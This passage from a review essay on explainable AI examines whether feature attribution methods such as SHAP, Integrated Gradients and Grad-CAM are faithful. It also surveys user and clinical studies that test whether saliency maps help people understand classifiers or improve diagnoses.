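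Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scrambling test. They prove that maps of pure noise get very good scores, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also point out that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot use it, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. The scrambling test ranks these methods in the opposite order.

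These objections show that the test cannot rank methods, and that passing it proves little. Researchers still use it, but with more care. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, applies it but drops the structural similarity measure because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. A failure still matters to someone looking at a particular map. If a network with random weights would have produced the same heatmap, the heatmap gives a radiologist no reason to believe that the classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung, even if it highlights the right place.

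### Methods that disagree

Someone who cannot check an explanation against the right answer might run several methods and trust them if they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They worried when methods differed on which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether they counted for or against the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the scores themselves did not bother them, since 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

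Krishna and colleagues turned these worries into measures. The simplest is the share of the k most important features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

Stricter versions count a feature only if its rank, its sign or both also match. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data.

| Data | Finding |
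|---|---|
| COMPAS risk labels, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants |
| News sentences, scored by word | Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words |
| Photographs, scored by segment | LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings had a correlation of 0.001 |

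Random sampling is not the main cause of the disagreement between methods. For the COMPAS data, the researchers computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features and gave the other methods enough samples for their results to stabilize. The methods compute different quantities, as LIME and SHAP did for the loan applicant, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But a user who treats both results as answers to the same question will be misled by at least one.

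In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements and gradient × input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows which explanation was accurate for that model. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky because, when a model relies on an unexpected shortcut, it favours the explanation that hides the shortcut.

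Few participants had a better approach in their own work. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 people who had encountered the problem (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no solution. The other two suggested measuring something like fidelity. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately make attributions misleading while barely changing the model's predictions.

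### Two models with the same score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can fail to reveal how a model behaves near the case the user is examining, even when the scores are computed perfectly, so better software would not solve the problem.

Suppose a loan applicant sees a score for one feature and wants to know whether raising that feature a little would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises, and the alternative that it falls. The applicant follows some rule h, which takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

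specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(attribution) over all models in F₀,

sensitivity = lowest value of h(attribution) over all models in F₁.

F₀ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and F₁ those for which the alternative is true. A rule that ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. This is random guessing. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are,

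specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

In other words, no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about. This is normally true, since the baseline is usually something like a black image or the whole training set. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and follow connected straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

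An example with a single feature x shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B: rises with slope 3 to x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C: stays at 0.5 until x = 0.5, then f(x) = x | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Integrated Gradients computes this score for model B by averaging a slope of 3 over half the path and −1 over the other half. The feature x therefore gets a score of 1 in both models, but raising x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

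Any rule that uses only the score must treat A and B alike. If it rejects "raising x raises the output" with probability τ, its specificity is at most 1 − τ because of model A, and its sensitivity is at most τ because of model B, so the two cannot sum to more than 1. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours by changing the models outside the user's range until their scores match. Model C shows the reverse problem, since it behaves exactly like A near x = 1 but gets half the score.

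A positive score therefore does not imply that raising a feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the feature has no effect. Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the rules had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival.

### How far the theorem reaches

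The theorem concerns the worst case across a class of models, so the networks people actually train may be better behaved than model B. If the user knows that a model is linear, for example, the scores do reveal its slopes. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. This is what the applicant needs to know, though a gradient is guaranteed to be right only for tiny changes. The score of 1 for model B correctly measures how far the output rose from the baseline, but the applicant asked a different question.

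A further result suggests that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differed in sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of the curves.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded whether the output was higher after an increase or a decrease, and whether it varied unusually much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel. Hardly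 anyone needs to know how brightening one pixel would change the output, so the image results are weak evidence about larger features such as a patch of lung or a chest drain.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task first and then running the model on the inputs relevant to it. In the example, the applicant can find out whether an increase helps by running each model at x = 1.1.

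Suppose an engineer instead wants to know whether a model uses a certain feature. The engineer can try n random values close to the actual one and conclude that the model uses the feature if the output changes. This never raises a false alarm. Suppose that moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. The method then detects the effect with probability

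1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five queries detect it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of success per query falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detection requires roughly 20,000 queries.

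Direct queries therefore suit narrow questions, such as whether a chest drain affects the label, but not an open search through every part of an X-ray. An attribution could still help the engineer choose what to test. The engineer would treat a bright patch over the drain as a hypothesis, then edit the drain out of many X-rays and check whether the classifier's labels change.

### Rankings that change with retraining

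Even an explanation that is right about one model may not survive retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They would like such a ranking to be

- faithful, so that a feature with a higher attribution in the model ranks higher,
- stable, so that the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and
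- complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features and has nothing to do with scores that add up.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and that retraining can produce one model that scores income higher and another that scores the debt ratio higher. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores the debt ratio higher. Caraker and colleagues also checked their four-line proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

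The argument depends mainly on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of the features. This is plausible when features are correlated, because they carry much of the same information. In boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another, the feature that happens to be used first absorbs the shared information and leaves less for the others. With a correlation of 0.9 between features, Caraker and colleagues found that the favoured feature appeared in about 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on the depth of the trees. Retraining with another random seed can favour a different feature. If two features are fully interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank higher.

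Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because the survey would have missed many milder cases. A lender that must tell applicants the main reason for a refusal could end up giving a reason that depends on the random seed.

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. In their tests, this reduced reversals to below 1%. However, the average describes what models of this kind tend to use, not what the lender's own model used. A regulator comparing lending practices may prefer the average, but an applicant refused by one particular model needs an explanation of that model, even if the explanation would change with retraining. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley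 values for that model remain correct.

### The reply that people ask the wrong question

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution methods against most of these findings. They argue that each failure occurs when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer. For example, someone might read a gradient as the effect of a large change, or a Shapley value as a causal effect in the world.

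They apply the same reasoning to disagreement between methods. Before concluding that two methods conflict, a researcher should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, with the same baseline and the same meaning of "off", and that neither result is distorted by too few samples. By this standard, most of the conflicts Krishna and colleagues counted are comparisons of different quantities.

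The reply works well for the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. SHAP and Integrated Gradients correctly report that model B's output rose by 1 from the baseline, and the mistake is to read this as advice to raise x. The reply also works for the ranking result, where the regulator and the applicant want to know different things. It is less convincing for guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey trace that failure to the method's altered rule for passing gradients back, but knowing the cause does not give us a question about the network that the resulting map answers.

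The reply also makes it harder to defend the view that explanations need not depend on the user. If a score is correct only as the answer to a particular question, someone has to specify that question before anyone can call the score correct. Sarpong and Commey accept this. Their checklist for researchers begins with a section on specifying the question, including the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.

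Those choices depend on what the user wants to know. In the earlier loan example, both baselines gave credit history a correct score, but only the comparison with a successful applicant addressed why the loan was refused. Researchers can check whether each score is accurate without consulting the applicant, but that check can't determine which accurate score the applicant should receive.

### What would settle the matter

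The most direct test of accuracy uses models whose behaviour is already known. The espresso and baboon pictures are one example. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran another such test by adding a misleading feature only after training, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. Several methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, then rated the pixel as important. Tan and colleagues count this as an error because the network never learned to use the pixel. However, a network can react to something it did not see in training, in which case the rating would be correct. Changing the pixel and rerunning the network would show whether it reacts, so any test with a planted feature should include this step.

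To test explanations of the subtler shortcuts in real networks, researchers could state the user's question as a prediction about the model. If radiologists want to know whether a classifier relies on chest drains, researchers could edit the drains out of several hundred X-rays, record how far each output falls, and check whether the heatmaps had predicted which outputs would fall most. They would have to repeat the experiment on several networks, since a method that works on one may fail on another.

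A method that predicted these changes well would be accurate for that question, regardless of its axioms or its score on the scrambling tests. It should also be compared with querying the model directly, using the same amount of computation. If a few edited X-rays reveal more about the drain than the heatmap does, the hospital has little reason to use the heatmap for that purpose.

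## Whether more faithful explanations help people understand the model

Researchers who rank explanation methods by computed faithfulness scores usually assume that explanations with better scores help people understand the model better. If that were true, the scores could replace tests with people. Most experiments on this assumption use forward simulation, where people try to predict the model's output. These experiments suggest that large errors in an explanation affect people's understanding, but that the usual scores don't reliably predict which method people will learn most from.

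### An experiment that varied only faithfulness

Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would label a jagged line A or B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (A) or a valley (B) added across 30 of them. Random walks have similarly large peaks and valleys of their own, so it was hard to tell by eye which one determined the label. A heatmap over the line showed which part the AI had used, but people still had to see whether the line rose or fell there.

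The researchers made some of the heatmaps less faithful by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways, so that it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55% instead of 100%. Each person saw heatmaps with only one level of overlap. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

This design isolates faithfulness better than a comparison of real methods, whose maps also differ in sharpness and clutter. The heatmaps had the same colours and smoothness at every level of faithfulness, and only their position changed. The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and did not have to estimate faithfulness by deleting features. Participants also had no prior knowledge to help them, whereas anyone can guess how a network will classify a clear photo of a horse.

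| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a slight gain. Accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues see as a sign of a threshold. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points), so a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results just as well.

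Of the 51 people who received perfect explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, but faithfulness can't explain why people with the same perfect heatmaps did so differently. Some participants may not have understood what a heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the highlighting, not the line beneath it.

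Every group had heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the worst ones misled people or merely failed to help. It also tested only one kind of error. The errors of real methods may be scattered across an image, and an overlap of 85% doesn't correspond to any particular deletion score. So it is unclear whether existing methods differ enough for users to benefit from the better one.

### Earlier tests with real networks

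Studies of real image classifiers had already found that saliency maps help less than one might hope. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and whether the network had classified each correctly. The half who also saw saliency maps for those images, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = 0.045).

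Across both groups, people predicted the network's output well when it was right (79.4%) but did worse than chance when it missed an animal (36.7%) or detected one that wasn't there (46.9%). They expected it to be right 67% of the time, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 43% of the time. The maps changed what people thought the network relied on. Those who saw them more often mentioned things a map can highlight, such as legs and outlines, and less often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this could distract people from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, that also affect the output but have no particular location to highlight.

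Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran larger experiments, with 1,150 online workers and six attribution methods. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice. They did not see maps during the tests. This matters because a map can leak the answer. If a method always produced brighter maps for one class, people could predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the classifier. The researchers measured usefulness by the ratio

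utility = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps,

which they combined across the three rounds. A value above 1 means that the maps helped, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Two plant families, from their leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
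| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky task repeats Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment, in which the classifier relied on the background, and adds the comparison group that theirs lacked. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM's maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had studied only the images. Another group, whose maps came from a program that never used the classifier, did no better than people without maps, so the gain came from what Grad-CAM's maps showed rather than from having something extra to look at.

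No method helped on the fox task, where half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. The best method also varied by task. Grad-CAM was the most useful for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients were among the least useful for that task but did as well as any method on the leaves.

Colin and colleagues scored every method with the deletion test, a measure of faithfulness, and found at most a weak relationship between the scores and usefulness, and if anything a negative one. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a method by its deletion score. However, they used only one measure of faithfulness, and the maps they compared also differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that faithfulness itself is useless. Baer and colleagues' experiment suggests that faithfulness has some use.

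Colin and colleagues blame the result for the foxes on maps showing only location. Snow and grass look so different that highlighting the background is enough to reveal the rule. But the two foxes have similar ears, so someone who learns that the classifier uses the ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with which fox. Consistent with this explanation, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike by a computed measure. But there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

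### A heatmap designed to give the answer

If real saliency maps fail because they are inaccurate or unclear, an ideal one should succeed. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested this on 43 people with some experience of machine learning. In one task, participants decided which of two models was more likely to be right about whether a photograph contained a bus or train. In the other, they judged whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's prediction.

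Some participants received maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others received maps that the researchers had made, using simple rules, to reveal the correct response. In the first task, for example, a model's map highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train, and another object if it had not. Anyone who worked out this rule could have told from the maps what both models had predicted.

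| What people saw during the test | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal maps | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the study had seven groups of about six people each, so it could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. The study is better evidence that people misread maps than that ideal maps are useless, because participants interpreted the ideal maps in widely varying ways even though the rules behind them were simple.

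The written answers suggest that maps can also draw attention away from easier clues. In the blur task, most people without maps noticed that the prediction never changed if the model had initially found no bus or train. Only about one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this. People who had maps during the test tended to describe reading each map, while those who had seen maps only in training more often compared the new image with earlier ones.

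### Three ways to choose the best method

Researchers can compare saliency methods by computing scores, testing people or asking people for their opinions. Kares, Speith and colleagues did all three in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), with 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology. Each person saw maps from one method for 12 kinds of object. For each kind, they estimated how often the classifier was right and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

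| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Further images predicted wrongly | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Computed scores on which the method did best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People learned most from Grad-CAM, though its lead was small and its advantage over guided backpropagation in the second row could be due to chance. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, had the best computed scores. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would also do best with people.

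They also checked whether each score predicted how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy from a particular method's maps. In 7 of the 12 significant associations, maps with better scores went with worse estimates. Both of the deletion score's significant associations were in the expected direction, but neither was for Grad-CAM. These results come from only 12 kinds of object, so a few unusual ones could have produced an association. Still, a company that chose the method with the most wins on these seven scores would have chosen the wrong one for its users.

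### Developers, who should find explanations easiest to use

If post-hoc explanations help anyone understand a model, they should help data scientists, who know what a model is, can inspect the data and have the authority to change both. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Five used SHAP, and six used an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

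The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This produced an obvious spike at that age in the charts, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One saw that age 38 seemed to raise income the most and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

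Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For each chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores represented. About half saw charts whose labels had been rearranged to make the least important features look the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, which shows that they paid some attention to the content, but they found the explanations no less reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model. Some participants in the first study had trusted SHAP partly because it was public and popular.

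Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later compared such charts with ordinary programming work in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar census data and a model. Those with SHAP's charts answered 42.4% correctly and took 4.6 minutes on average, while those without a ready-made tool answered 59.2% correctly and took 19.7 minutes. The interpretable model's charts did little better than SHAP's, at 44.2%, and two interactive tools did no better than SHAP's. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so people with tools did little better than the 40% expected from guessing.

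The tools may not be as harmful as this suggests. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong option to match what a hasty reader would conclude from the charts. People without a tool could also get much of the same information by running code for feature importance or opening hints, and they used about twice as many hints as the SHAP group. The experiment therefore compared people who were given an explanation with people who had to work for one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that the charts encouraged people to settle for the first plausible answer. Their results also suggest that replacing post-hoc explanations with an interpretable model would not solve the problem, at least for hurried readers.

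Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models used them as shortcuts. They tested feature attributions, rankings of influential training cases, and a method that measures a model's response to concepts. All were ineffective at revealing the shortcut when the user did not know which signal to look for, particularly when the signal was not a distinct object, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that did not use the signal.

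This fits with the success of the husky experiments, because snow is familiar and easy to see once a map highlights it. A chest drain would also be easy to spot, but the blur or contrast of a particular X-ray machine would not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and concludes that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. But a program can measure differences between two sets of explanations that might be too subtle for an engineer to notice or interpret.

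### Why liking an explanation differs from understanding the model

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned against relying on people's opinions of whether an explanation helped them, although asking for opinions is much easier than testing people. Baer and colleagues' data support the warning. At 70% and 55% overlap, where people's predictions were close to guessing, 40% and 37% of them still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect explanations, 59% agreed. People's five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (0.24 at most).

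One reason is that people can't see whether an explanation is faithful. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps looked equally tidy at every level, and only the feedback during practice could have revealed that some highlighted the wrong place. Most users of a real model never get such feedback on their idea of how it works. They can judge only whether an explanation is clear and plausible, and an inaccurate one can be both. Clarity alone can persuade people. The data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 didn't know why it was there but thought the chart showed it clearly.

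Ratings were somewhat more informative when the explanations were perfect, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. This helps little in practice, because a researcher would need to know an explanation was faithful before trusting people's ratings of it.

Forward simulation is also an imperfect test of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well from perfect heatmaps, only 12 could describe its rule. The others may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to put the rule into words, or may have had a wrong idea of the rule that happened to give good predictions. Baer and colleagues, citing Buçinca and colleagues, add that success on such proxy tasks does not necessarily mean a person and an AI will perform well together.

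### What would settle the question

A computed score could replace tests with people if it reliably predicted their results. To check this, researchers could apply Baer and colleagues' design to real networks with planted shortcuts, varying the faithfulness of the heatmaps while keeping their appearance the same. They would need a group without heatmaps and more levels of faithfulness between 70% and 100%, where the differences between good methods may lie. They should also hide the heatmaps during the test or make sure they can't reveal the answer. If ranking the heatmaps by deletion score gave the same order as ranking them by how well people understood the network, across many tasks, developers could use the score to choose methods for similar tasks.

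Baer and colleagues also suggest separately varying whether the AI is right. Their simulated AI never made a mistake, so a faithful heatmap always highlighted the feature that determined the true class. When a classifier relies on a chest drain, a faithful heatmap highlights the drain, which is medically the wrong feature, and a radiologist might conclude that the heatmap is broken rather than the classifier. An experiment could measure how often that happens.

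Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task with online workers costs about $50. Researchers could use such cheap studies to rule out scores that fail even with laypeople, then test the rest with radiologists and engineers.

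## Whether explanations improve the decisions of the people who use them

A radiologist could learn to predict a classifier's output perfectly and still treat the wrong patients. A hospital needs to know whether she makes better diagnoses with the output and an explanation than with the output alone. Many studies of experts leave out that comparison, and the best of those that include it have found little or no benefit from the explanations.

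### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons judged the scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, give the results:

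| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan alone | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and saliency map | 88.5% |

Seeing the AI's prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Seeing the map as well added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, even though the map came last and so gave them another look at the scan. The AI alone was 88.0% accurate, so a neurosurgeon who simply copied it would have been about as accurate as these neurosurgeons were with all the help they were given.

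The small gain is probably not due to a poor choice of saliency method. According to the study's preprint, the researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 common methods because it did best on a computed test of how faithfully the maps reflect the model. The map seems to have changed few decisions. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes it prompted were wrong. If the rest were right, a gain of 0.8 percentage points across 875 decisions implies about 18 changes.

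Without the middle condition, the researchers would have found that an AI with saliency maps improved accuracy by six points, and readers might have credited the maps. Several studies lack such a condition. Yan and colleagues, whose breast ultrasound system compares images with prototypes, had nine radiologists judge each case unaided and then showed them the matched prototypes and the AI's risk estimate together, so any improvement could have come from the estimate.

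In Rainey, Bond and colleagues' *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), 94 radiographers and students looked for injuries on X-rays of arms and hands. They all saw a heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so no group saw the diagnosis alone. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at images with an injury.

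Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, make the same criticism of a well-known 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues. In that study, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either, but nobody used the model without SHAP.

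### Fifty-one studies in medical imaging

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They found 51, almost half of them published in 2025. Feature attributions appeared in 37 studies, examples in 11 and explanations based on clinical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks, in 6. The median number of participants was 10. Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

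They also classified the results of studies that measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review in the third row is not good evidence that explanations improve diagnosis, because it accepts comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all, as well as with clinicians who had an AI without explanations. One of its leading positive examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the AI's prediction. Nobody can tell how many of the 23 positive studies show a benefit from explanations without re-sorting them by the comparison they used.

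The eight studies with a low risk of bias are more informative. According to the review's descriptions, most measured satisfaction, perceived usefulness or comprehension. Only two compared clinicians' accuracy with and without explanations of the same AI's output, and neither found that explanations improved diagnosis. One is the neurosurgeon study. In the other, Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI for breast cancer, and the clinicians were most accurate with the least detail.

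Safety has received the least attention. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered it, and only six tested it directly, for instance by including cases the AI got wrong. Both positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians think harder, not from standard heatmaps. No study measured whether patients did better, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether their use of explanations changed with experience.

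Newer studies still often measure users' opinions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI. Each of three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system than when it gave no explanation. This doesn't show that the radiologists staged cancers more accurately.

### Emergency physicians and radiologists

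Ud Din and colleagues give particular weight to a study of 45 emergency physicians, which they describe as the only real-time deployment in the review. They report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses when chest X-rays came with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The original paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), does not support this account.

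Carlile and colleagues installed their system in two emergency departments in California during the first wave of the pandemic. The colours on each X-ray showed the model's own estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each point, not a Grad-CAM explanation. The physicians answered up to three short questions about 202 of the X-rays. For 41 of these (20%), they said the system had contributed to their decisions, most often about treatment, further tests or how long the patient stayed. Six of the 41 answers mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the system, and some of those tests were positive.

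The physicians could decline to answer, and the researchers had no comparison group and did not check whether the decisions were accurate. The study therefore can't show whether the system improved care, let alone whether the explanations did. It should not count as evidence that heatmaps fail in live use.

A mammography experiment is more relevant to over-reliance. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues had 92 radiologists score both breasts on 15 mammograms using the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists could click to see suggestions they believed came from a real AI, but the researchers had written the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

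Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others had a heatmap plus a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

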